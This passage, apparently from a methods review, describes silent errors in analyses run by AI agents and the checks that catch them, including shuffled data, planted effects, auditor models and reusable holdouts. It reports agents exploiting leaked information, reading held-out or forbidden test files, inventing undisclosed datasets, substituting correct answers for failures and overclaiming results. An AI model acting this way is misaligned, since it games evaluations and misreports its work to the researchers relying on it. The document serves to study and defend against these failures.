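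Preparing the data before splitting it can also leak information. In a study that measures thousands of genes in a small number of patients, an analyst may first pick the genes that best separate sick from healthy people. As *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) recounts, Ambroise and McLachlan showed that picking them with all the samples, including those meant for testing, severely biases the estimated error. Leakage can also come from SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare outcome by blending similar real ones. If the analyst applies it before the split, some artificial training cases are near-copies of test cases.

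Researchers were making these mistakes long before agents existed. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields. The standard remedy is to repeat every preparation step using only the training data. Researchers know this remedy well but rarely apply it in the code they publish.

Leakage can also determine the result of a hypothesis test. For example, the misleading comparison of drug X patients who had renewed their prescription on day 14 used two weeks of future information to choose the treated group.

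### Why optimising accuracy selects for leaks

A leaking column usually improves accuracy on the held-out data as well as on the training data, because both contain the same late information. An agent that chooses columns by their effect on the score will therefore tend to keep it. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on models that predict death in hospital, starting with a test that used no language model. A simple program started with no columns and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the score. It selected every leaking column in all ten runs, and on average it added the first one before the third step.

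They measured accuracy with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who died, averaged as the model flags more and more patients, so it is more informative when deaths are rare. The apparent score comes from a model fitted with the leaking columns, and the leakage-free score comes from the same model refitted without them.

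| Model | Patients | Apparent AUPRC | Leakage-free AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | Synthetic | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Baseline with extra weight on deaths | Synthetic | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression, admission data only | Synthetic | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expert's model, admission data only | Synthetic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Code-writing agent (Qwen 2.5 14B) | 12 Chinese hospitals | 0.28 | 0.14 |

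Someone choosing among the synthetic models by apparent score would pick the naive baseline, although logistic regression is better for newly arrived patients. Leakage is harder to detect from AUROC than from AUPRC. In 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public research database, it raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07, which could be mistaken for an ordinary improvement.

Language-model agents behaved much like the simple program when their only instruction was to maximise AUROC. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used leaking columns in all ten runs. When they were also told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither used leaking columns in any of ten runs. In a separate chat-based test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaks under both sets of instructions. The added instruction had worked less well on the older models that Bao and colleagues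 tested in August. DeepSeek V3 still used leaking columns in nine runs out of ten, and GPT-4o in four.

The ten leaky runs arguably reflect a fault in the request as much as in the agent, since nobody had specified when the hospital would use the model. This is a good reason to include the time of prediction in the specification. Ten clean runs are weak evidence of safety, though, because they are compatible with a true leakage rate as high as 31%. Leakage may also depend on how easy the columns are to recognise. In a very small test, the Qwen agent leaked in three of five runs with normal column names and in all five usable runs with opaque or misleading ones.

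Sometimes the leaked information includes the answer itself. In one task that Fei and colleagues used, the agent had to learn the solution of an equation from training examples. The agent found the exact solution in the accompanying documentation and submitted that formula without opening the training data. Its error was close to zero, but the result did not show whether the method could learn anything.

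### Leakage through repeated scoring

Luo and colleagues checked whether either of two systems was training on the test labels by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of those labels. Even a system that had learned the rule perfectly could then be expected to score no more than 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the flipped labels. Neither system trained on the test labels in any of the 40 runs. Six runs scored above the expected maximum, but for other reasons.

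Both systems used the test data more indirectly. Each runs several experiments, then has a language model with access to the test results pick the best one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the model five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and then reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterward. It never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time when it had the highest test score. In Agent Laboratory, the worst candidate's share rose from 1% to 10%.

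Choosing the best of many experiments by test score inflates the result, even if every experiment is honest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a task in which each label is a coin flip, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. An agent that made 100 random sets of guesses for 100 such labels and kept the best set would score about 62% on those labels, but would average 50% on new ones.

### Invented data

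The six runs that scored above the ceiling had changed the data. Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% after using only part of the dataset. The AI Scientist v2 scored 97% or more in four runs and just over the ceiling in a fifth. In all five, it used a subset of the data or generated its own dataset, although its instructions included a script for loading the real one. Another Agent Laboratory run also used a made-up dataset but scored below the ceiling. According to the logs, this was done to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes did not either.

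Readers of those papers would have been unlikely to notice the errors. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including leakage, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing. When it was also given the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues had planted many of the flaws, so these figures may not apply to flaws that arise naturally.

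Agents hide invented data less often when they are allowed to report failure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven models received tasks with empty or insufficient data and were not allowed to report a failure. When the researchers lifted that ban, undisclosed synthetic data fell to 3.2% of runs. Agents still used synthetic data in 55.6% of runs, but they usually disclosed it. The "not testable" outcome in the drug X specification also lets an agent report failure, but the program should stop there, because even disclosed synthetic data is not evidence about the drug.

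### Conclusions that exceed the result

Correct analysis code can still lead to a false claim. One of the astrophysics research tasks was to fit a model of the universe to the distances of exploding stars. CMBAgent recovered the share of dark energy almost exactly and scored 0.97 out of 1. It also reported a value for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, but these data cannot determine that constant unless the stars' true brightness is known from elsewhere.

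The reported value reflected the range that the agent had allowed, from 50 to 90. The midpoint, 70, is close to the accepted value, so the number would look right even to an astronomer. The error shows in the uncertainty, which is as wide as the range the agent started with. Rawat and Flek's own instructions asked for an estimate of the constant, though they criticise the agent for making one at all, and the agent's failure was that it did not warn them.

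Another task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. The agent's five attempts gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. None was close to the published value, and none came with a caveat. A researcher who ran the agent only once would have missed this spread, which makes it obvious that the estimates are unreliable.

In the most common failure that Fei and colleagues found, the agent had already written down the objection to its own claim. In one run forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, the agent noticed that its baseline was broken. It could have fixed the baseline with one line of code, but it left it as it was and opened the abstract with the claim that depended on it. Fei and colleagues point out that an agent's self-review is only more text, and that nothing in these systems forces the report to change in response.

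An agent can run an invalid analysis without relying on the result in its report. In their expert audit of reports on industrial quality control, Peng and colleagues examined 32 cases in which an agent had run an analysis that the data did not permit. Seventeen of the reports stated a conclusion or recommended an action that had been ruled out. The other 15 left the result out or used an acceptable alternative. Reports also overclaimed in 30% of the audited cases where the data did permit the next analysis.

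### Do stronger models make fewer silent errors?

Improving an agent can at first turn visible errors into silent ones. Rawat and Flek ran the 14 CAMB tasks ten times in each of three setups. GPT-4o-mini on its own failed to produce a usable output 91% of the time, a failure the user can see. CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation produced an output 62% of the time, but in 47% of all attempts the output was silently wrong, meaning that the curve was wrong even though the settings were mostly right. About three-quarters of the outputs the user would have received were therefore wrong in this way.

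With the documentation, CMBAgent produced an output 96% of the time and did well on 12 of the 14 tasks. It therefore made far fewer silent errors, but these errors now outnumbered the visible failures. The experiments varied the help given to an old model, so they can only suggest what happens as models improve.

Fei and colleagues found that differences between models depended on the kind of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Claims unsupported by the agent's own files were about equally common in all eight systems. Across all kinds of failure, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,396, about 23% fewer than Qwen3.7-Max's 1,818. Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the total.

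*gwBenchmarks* (2026) also found such errors when it tested 13 agent configurations, including one with Claude Opus 4.8, on eight problems in gravitational-wave astronomy. The saved files contained faults in evaluation, verification and reporting even where the code had run successfully. An agent that did well on one task could still produce these faults on another.

Stronger models seem to invent less and follow explicit limits better, as the LeakBench runs with GPT-6 Astra suggest. Readers cannot see most of the remaining errors in a finished report. Fei and colleagues argue that better models are unlikely to remove unsupported claims, because agents can already catch these claims by comparing their reports with their own files, but nothing requires them to do so. That argument is plausible but untested, since the study did not try adding such a requirement, and its models are now a generation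 or more behind the best.

Some later systems build requirements of this kind into the software around the model. The astrophysics pipeline, from November 2026, requires a record of where each result came from and accepts a new tool only after automatic checks and a code review by a language model. Many earlier safeguards relied on instructions, debate between agents or a reviewing agent, all of which depend on the model's own reasoning. In LeakBench, a fixed rule that dropped every column recorded after the prediction removed the leaks on the synthetic task without a language model. However, the rule relies on the agent to declare the source of each column, so it would not catch a false declaration.

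## Checking the analysis before believing the result

Seven kinds of check can catch a silent error before anyone relies on the result. None catches everything, and a check that takes little effort often finds errors that a more laborious one misses, so it makes sense to work down this table from the top.

| Check | Usual cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions on row counts and ranges | Seconds | Duplicated or lost rows, missing-value codes, impossible dates | Anything that leaves plausible values, such as an omitted covariate |
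| Recomputing reported numbers from logs and output files | Minutes | Invented or altered numbers in the report | Errors made before the number reached the file |
| Shuffled data with no effect | Hundreds of runs | Standard errors that are too small, picking the best of several tests | Confounding, and programs that never find anything |
| Simulated data with a planted effect | Hundreds of runs and a simulation | Lost rows, reversed signs, low power | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
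| Independent re-implementation | A second program | Coding slips, gaps in the specification | A wrong specification, mistakes common to both programs |
| Audit by another model | Cents to dollars | Code that differs from the report, leakage, invented data | Mistakes the auditor would also make |
| Expert review | Hours of skilled work | False assumptions about the subject | Small discrepancies in long code |

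### Assertions and recomputed numbers

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when a condition fails. Four of them would catch several of the errors described earlier for drug X:

```
assert rows after joining kidney tests == rows before      # duplicated patients
assert every next admit_date >= discharge_date             # another patient's admission
assert every kidney result is blank or between 0 and 200   # 999 used for "missing"
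assert every hospital has at least one readmission         # a hospital that writes "E"
```

None of these checks would reveal that the program never adjusted for age. The limits for the assertions belong in the specification, because an agent that can edit them may loosen one to get past a crash.

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that runs scripts like these before any model reads the work and lets no model overrule a failed script. Dong and Chen tested it on 30 small batches of synthetic results, of which 20 contained a total of 43 planted defects and 10 were clean. The scripts alone found 17 of the defects and raised no false alarms.

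Models are a poor substitute for scripts that check numbers. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen told an auditing model to convert units before reporting that two numbers disagreed. The model used the right constant and inputs, but its multiplication was off by up to 20 times the discrepancy it was judging. A four-line script made the same comparison correctly every time.

Recomputing reported numbers takes almost as little effort if the agent has saved its outputs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

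In the same studies, the numbers are often misinterpreted. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A service returns these errors when it receives too many requests. Recomputing the plot from the files would not have caught the mistake, because it would have produced the same plot.

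A plot can help when a number is correct but misleading, as when a single extreme tumour produced a significant correlation. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent draw a chart for each finding and then keep, qualify or reconsider its interpretation. The resulting reports scored well, but GPT-5.1 both wrote and graded them, so the scores are weak evidence.

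### Shuffled data

Shuffling creates a negative control, a dataset known to contain no effect. For drug X, a script reassigns the `discharge_meds` entries at random among the patients. The shuffled entries are unrelated to who returned to hospital, so any significant difference is a false positive.

With 200 shuffled copies of the data and a threshold of 0.05, a sound program should reject the null hypothesis about 200 × 0.05 = 10 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. A count of 24 is 4.5 standard deviations too high. That would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 checks, so it signals a fault. Far fewer than 10 rejections would suggest that the test is too cautious and will miss real effects. The count has to include both significant rises and significant falls, since only about five copies should show a significant fall.

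Running the program on 20 copies of the data in which the null hypothesis is true is too few to reliably distinguish a sound program from a faulty one. At the 5% level, a sound program should produce one rejection on average, but it will produce three or more about 8% of the time. A faulty program that rejects true null hypotheses 10% of the time would produce three or more only 32% of the time. With 200 copies, flagging any program that produces 17 or more rejections would catch the faulty one about 79% of the time and wrongly flag a sound one about 2% of the time.

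Where the program shuffles the data affects whether the check catches an error. Suppose a faulty join has turned 2,000 patients into 8,000 rows. If the script shuffles the original patient file, each patient's four rows stay together, and about 65 of the 200 shuffled copies give a significant result. If it shuffles the 8,000 rows after the join, rows for the same patient land in different groups, only about 10 copies give a significant result, and the program passes despite the error. Similarly, if whole wards adopted the drug together, the script has to shuffle wards instead of patients.

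Shuffling cannot detect confounding. If doctors give drug X mostly to mild cases, a direct comparison makes the drug look useful, but shuffling spreads mild and severe cases evenly between the treated and untreated groups, which removes the confounding along with any real effect. A broken program that always returns "inconclusive" would also pass a check that only flags too many rejections.

### A planted effect

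A script can test whether the program detects a real effect by adding one to the shuffled copies. Suppose 18% of patients return within 30 days. The script randomly picks 28% of the treated patients who returned and deletes their readmissions from the raw files. This lowers the treated group's risk to 13%, so the true effect is a fall of 5 percentage points.

With 820 patients in each group, the test has about 80% power, so about 160 of 200 copies should give a significant fall. The estimates should average 5 points, and about 190 of the confidence intervals should contain that value.

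These numbers can reveal errors that shuffling misses. Suppose a fifth of the patients come from a hospital whose patient IDs lost their leading zeros in one file. The program finds no readmissions there in either group, so the shuffled data look fine. But its estimate of the planted fall averages 4 points instead of 5, and chance would typically move an average over 200 copies by only about 0.13 points. A reversed sign would be even more obvious, because the planted fall would appear as a rise.

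A simulation tests only what its author thought to include. If one agent writes both the simulation and the analysis, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. For this reason, the causal pipeline of Girshovitz and colleagues hides its simulated data from the coding agent.

### Rerunning the whole agent

Running a finished script on shuffled data tests the script, but not the choices the agent made while writing it. If the agent tried five models on the real data and kept the significant one, that script may still pass. To test the choices, the agent has to redo the analysis from scratch on each shuffled copy.

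In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, on 11 published datasets. The agent answered the question that came with each dataset on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the negative control, the researchers shuffled every column independently.

They also made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the names while leaving the descriptions correct, and opened the question with a strong prior belief in "yes" or in "no" (counted as two changes). They tested each change in 20 runs on the real data and 20 on the shuffled data, for a total of 200 runs per dataset.

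The decision rule combines two checks. The Yes check passes if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50, using random resamples of the answers and a 0.05 threshold. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on real data with the distribution on shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers are separate and 1 if they are identical. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2. Passing both checks means the agent consistently answers yes and does so only when the data contain a signal.

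| Question | Mean answer, shuffled | Mean answer, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
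| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, five passed neither, and the schools dataset passed only the Yes check. A user who ran the agent once could have got a "yes" on any of the 11.

Rewolinski and colleagues read the schools result as a "yes" that may not come from the data, but the averages suggest a milder problem. The agent mostly said no to the shuffled schools data, and its answers on the real data varied widely, so the two sets of answers probably overlap because it sometimes said no to the real data too. The schools and mortgage results are also hard to tell apart. Eight datasets settled into their category within five to ten runs on the real data, but the mortgage dataset needed about 100.

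The strong "yes" answers on shuffled data had two main causes. Sometimes the agent misread its statistics. Asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, it found p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, almost no evidence of an effect, but answered 80. In other runs, it tried several analyses and relied on whichever was significant. In a run on chimpanzees' nut-cracking, age and help from another chimpanzee had no significant effect, but the agent gave "a weak yes" because sex did (p = 0.012).

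Asking for a confidence estimate would not have exposed these runs. A second copy of the agent read each analysis and predicted how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its predictions correlated at only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

Rewolinski and colleagues also planted signals of known size, and the agent's answers generally rose with the signal. But when the planted signal explained just 1% of the variation in the outcome, the agent's average answer was already above 50 on both the mortgage dataset and one about football referees. Large datasets make tiny effects statistically significant, so if a hospital cares only about drops of 5 points or more, it should compare the agent's answers on the hospital's data with the agent's answers on data containing a smaller effect.

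### A second program from the same specification

An independent re-implementation starts from the specification, without the first program or its result. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions that give agents the task and source materials but not the favoured hypothesis, which protects this independence.

Comparing intermediate counts is as useful as comparing final estimates. If the two programs treat blank `discharge_meds` entries differently, the group sizes will differ, which shows where the specification is incomplete. Even if the programs agree, both may contain the same error.

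When two programs disagree, someone has to be able to find out why. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes a dispute from autumn 2026. An anonymous author had one agent based on Claude and another based on ChatGPT repeat analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent check the results. The author reported problems but shared no data or code, and Zucman objected that science does not work this way. Without the code, readers cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from the papers or from the agents.

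### What auditors find

An auditor's success depends heavily on what it can read. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code. They took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and had a model make 25 of them false, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims.

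They scored the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with F1, which combines the share of its accusations that are right with the share of false claims it finds. An auditor that called all 50 claims false would score 0.67. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The second score was low partly because the auditor could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

The record also has to be easy to search. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems. In one, a false claim overstated a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and three of six auditors missed it because the summary only pointed to another file that held the true value. In the other, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used to both choose and evaluate the model. The record contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

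Two features of this trial make the auditor look better than it would in ordinary use. First, the planted errors were all mismatches between the report and the record, so an accurate report of a badly designed analysis would have passed. Second, half of the claims were false. An F1 of 0.965 is consistent with flagging 96.5% of false claims and 3.5% of true ones. At those rates, if a report had 50 claims and two were false, the auditor would flag about two claims correctly and nearly two wrongly.

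Queen and colleagues then gave eight researchers an hour to find errors in a paper that contained 36 planted ones. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 each, only about a tenth of the total, while the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group could not use any AI tools, so part of the gap may come from having any AI help at all.

The auditor also helped with errors that nobody had planted. During a protein-modelling project, it traced some stored predictions to a download of held-out test data, which the agent had been told to avoid. It identified the round in which this happened, so the team could restore an earlier checkpoint and continue with tighter controls.

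False alarms vary far more than detection rates:

| Checker | Flaws found | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts (Dong and Chen) | 17 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude-family auditor (Dong and Chen) | 38 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 auditor (Dong and Chen) | 41 of 43 | 10 of 10 |
| Text-only referees in an agent-run journal (Maier) | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

GPT-5.1 found the most defects but blocked all 30 batches, so its verdicts did not distinguish one batch from another. If Dong and Chen had assigned its objections to batches at random, about 32 of the 43 defects would still have matched one, because it raised so many. The figure for the Claude-family auditor is about 22.

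Many of GPT-5.1's false alarms seem to come from applying one rule literally, which required a source for every number in a results file. Some numbers in the clean batches had no source. The Claude-family auditor raised no false alarms in ten cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. An audit by a model from another company also found that Dong and Chen had mistakenly left the answer key in a public folder, so they treat the whole trial as exploratory.

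The referees in the last row worked for a journal that agents founded during the 936-agent experiment. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. The referees read only the text. On 10 of the 16 corrected drafts, they repeated the objection they had made to the broken version, because the corrected draft disclosed the weakness and they could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

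When the referees were unavailable, the journal's editor, an AI agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer significant.

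Running code also showed which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' objections into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 objections that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An author who dismissed every minor objection would therefore have missed some that changed the conclusion.

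### Experiments designed to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this kind of attack should be part of every result. An agent that reanalyzes the same dataset with different exclusions, covariates and tests produces more and more plausible stories, whereas repeated runs in software narrow the possibilities because each one can eliminate wrong programs. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time away from the next paper. An agent can attempt a refutation with as little effort as it takes to produce an analysis, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

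Researchers gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily an agent can produce a desired answer. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points (p = 0.855).

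These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent reported the change per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent did not refute the association, because the analysis it chose gave an interval more than twice as wide as the first agent's, too wide for a small effect to reach significance.

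An agent told to refute a claim can succeed by analysing the data badly. A reasonable rule is to count a refutation only if the interval around its estimate excludes the claimed effect, or if it shows that the original analysis finds effects where none can exist. For drug X, the agent could run the same program on admissions for skin infections, which a heart drug should not prevent. If treated patients have fewer of those too, they were probably healthier to begin with, which is confounding that a test on shuffled data would not reveal.

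Fa and Culjak go further and say that reanalysis is not enough. They would treat agents' findings in empirical science as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They point out that POPPER, which was built to falsify hypotheses, works only on existing databases. Their standard makes sense for causal claims like the one about drug X, which a randomised trial could test. It is harder to apply where experiments are impossible, as in much of astronomy, where researchers have to confirm findings with new observations instead.

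### Do models share blind spots?

These checks help less if the model trying to refute a claim makes the same mistakes as the model that produced it. Repeated attempts by one model can fail together, as GPT-5.4's did on P-Bench's hard tasks. Maier reports shared blind spots among the 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a similar account from a protein-design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped but could not guarantee correctness because the agents shared assumptions.

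Dong and Chen conclude that the auditor should come from a different developer. Their best evidence is that models tend to rate their own writing too highly. Later studies weakened that finding by showing that much of the preference reflects real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remained when researchers hid who had written what. Dong and Chen conjecture that models trained alike also miss the same errors, but their trial could not test this because a script had written the batches, so neither auditor was judging work by a model from its own family.

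They also use a version of the system in a chemistry project, where an OpenAI model audits work by a Claude-based agent. Over 21 audits, it raised 23 distinct problems, 20 of which led to a fix that passed a later audit. They did not compare it with an auditor from the agent's developer, so nobody knows how many of these problems Claude would have found.

Using an auditor model from a different developer takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but models from different developers are still trained on much of the same text. If a statistical mistake is common in published papers, every auditor may miss it. Checks that use row counts, shuffled labels and planted effects don't depend on what a model has learned, so they provide more independent evidence than a third or fourth auditor would.

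### What is left for an expert

Ding and colleagues note that agents now routinely calculate p-values, but there is no comparable system for determining whether the test is appropriate or has enough power. Experts' time is best spent on these judgments, since the researchers who had only a paper and its code found almost none of the planted errors in an hour.

In the genetics project of Queen and colleagues, the agent made an error that takes knowledge of the subject to recognise. It had to group paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestral gene, and did so by the first letters of their names. This put every gene starting with "CD" in one family, although those letters only mark molecules found on the surface of cells. The program ran and its row counts were right, but the error undermined the conclusion of that round. A biologist who knew what the names meant later found the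 error with the help of an audit agent.

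## Testing many hypotheses on the same data

A program can be free of bugs, suit its data and pass every check, yet still report an effect that does not exist. A sound test at the 0.05 level rejects about one true null hypothesis in twenty, so an agent that runs thousands of tests overnight can produce many false positives.

### Overfitting without a mistake

If an agent tests twenty false hypotheses at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that the chance exceeds 99% for a hundred hypotheses. These figures assume independent tests. When tests overlap, the chance is lower but usually still well above 5%.

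Searching for a pattern has the same effect. Suppose a hospital has 100 blood measurements for each of 100 patients, and none of the measurements is related to how long patients stay. Each will correlate slightly with length of stay by chance, and the strongest of the 100 correlations will typically be about 0.27. If it were the only one tested, a correlation of that size in 100 patients would have a p-value of 0.007. In new groups of patients, the same measurement's correlation with length of stay would average zero.

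This is overfitting, because the result describes a chance pattern in one dataset. An analyst who knows about all 100 tests can account for them with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.0005, and the correlation of 0.27 is no longer significant.

### When each result shapes the next question

About five of the 100 measurements will pass at the 0.05 level. Suppose the agent puts those five on a common scale, reverses the ones with negative correlations, adds them into a risk score, and tests whether the score predicts length of stay in the same patients. The correlation will be about 0.47, with a p-value just under one in a million. Multiplying the p-value by 101, the number of tests the agent ran, still leaves it below 0.0001. Yet the score is pure noise and would not predict length of stay in new patients.

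The correction fails because the agent used the data to choose its last hypothesis. Each measurement could have been added to the score, subtracted from it or left out, so there were 3¹⁰⁰ possible scores, and the earlier results led the agent to one that happened to fit these patients. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar simulation, known as Freedman's paradox, and explains that correcting for many tests is easy if the list of hypotheses is known and does not depend on the data. Adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on a dataset shape later hypotheses about it, breaks that condition.

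Agents are designed to work adaptively, and according to Ding and colleagues, a typical pipeline keeps no record of the comparisons an agent discards. An agent that runs many tests and reports the one that passes is p-hacking, even if no one intended it. A complete log would expose the discarded tests, but in the risk-score example, the correction failed even though the log was complete.

### Held-out data, used once

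The simplest remedy is to let the agent search freely in one part of the data and test its final hypothesis once on the rest. Because the held-out patients didn't influence the risk score, an ordinary p-value from them is valid no matter how the agent found the score.

The guarantee holds only the first time the holdout is used. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that if researchers consult a holdout repeatedly and revise the method in response, the holdout becomes part of the search. It also warns that success on held-out data does not establish a causal claim. If doctors gave drug X mostly to mild cases, they did so in both halves of the records, and the drug will look useful in both even if it has no effect.

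Holding data out also reduces power. If the drug X analysis holds out half of its 820 patients per group for the final test, the power of that test falls from 80% to about 51%.

Sargsyan's system gives every hypothesis its own held-out subset of the data, so no test depends on rows that influenced an earlier decision. This removes the adaptive dependence completely but greatly reduces the sample for each test. Splitting the 1,640 patients among twenty hypotheses about readmission would leave 82 for each test, with power of about 10%.

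Someone also has to keep the agent away from the held-out data. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write analysis code and gave it the exact location of the held-out file. Under ordinary instructions, none of the 50 programs tried to read the file. When Sargsyan instead rewarded only accuracy and told the model to load any data it could find, all 49 usable programs read it. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in an environment where the operating system had removed the file, and none could read it. That protection is simple enough to use routinely, but it works only for private data, because a public dataset may also be in a software library or the model's memory.

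### Using held-out data more than once

Reusing held-out data does less harm when the agent learns less from each answer. If an agent has received ten yes-or-no answers from the data, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so with everything else fixed, it can arrive at no more than 1,024 next hypotheses. Testing the next hypothesis at 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, therefore keeps its false positive rate to at most 5%. If each answer is instead a p-value with three decimal places, ten answers have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and no realistic threshold is strict enough.

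Dwork and colleagues use this argument for one method and a different argument for their reusable holdout, Thresholdout. An agent can use the training data without restriction but can access the held-out data only through an algorithm. The agent submits a quantity to average, such as whether a rule correctly predicts each patient's readmission. The algorithm compares the averages in the training and held-out data. If they are close, it confirms the training average and reveals nothing else. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added.

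For example, a rule might be right for 72% of training patients and 71% of held-out patients. The agent would learn only that the held-out score is close to 72%. If another rule scored 80% and 64%, the agent might receive 65%, which is the held-out score with noise added. The noise hides the influence of any single patient, which prevents the agent from gradually fitting its rules to the held-out set.

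The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, but its guarantee stops holding after it has exposed a limited number of overfitted rules. The guarantee also requires the records to be independent draws from one population, which patients on the same ward are not. It covers only the accuracy of averages, so an agent cannot simply submit p-values.

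*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that returns even less information. It is designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that score better on a benchmark. In each round, the system proposes several changes, and REUSE returns only which one, if any, it accepted. REUSE divides its permitted error among every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. With eight proposals per round and two earlier acceptances, there are 2,304 possible histories by round ten. If the total permitted error is 5%, the share for each comparison in that round is about two billionths, compared with 0.0016 in the first round.

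They tried it on predicting forest type from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every method ran 30 times. The table shows results with 2,000 examples in the reused evaluation set. A change counts as false if it did not improve results on 50,000 other examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False, over all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
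|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni for all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE probably did better than Bonferroni because it uses most of its permitted error early, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 examples, Bonferroni nearly caught up, gaining 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19. The method with no correction gained about as much as REUSE at both sizes, even though about a fifth of the changes it accepted on the smaller set were false. False acceptances may not matter much to someone who wants only a good classifier, but they matter far more in science, where each accepted change would be a published claim.

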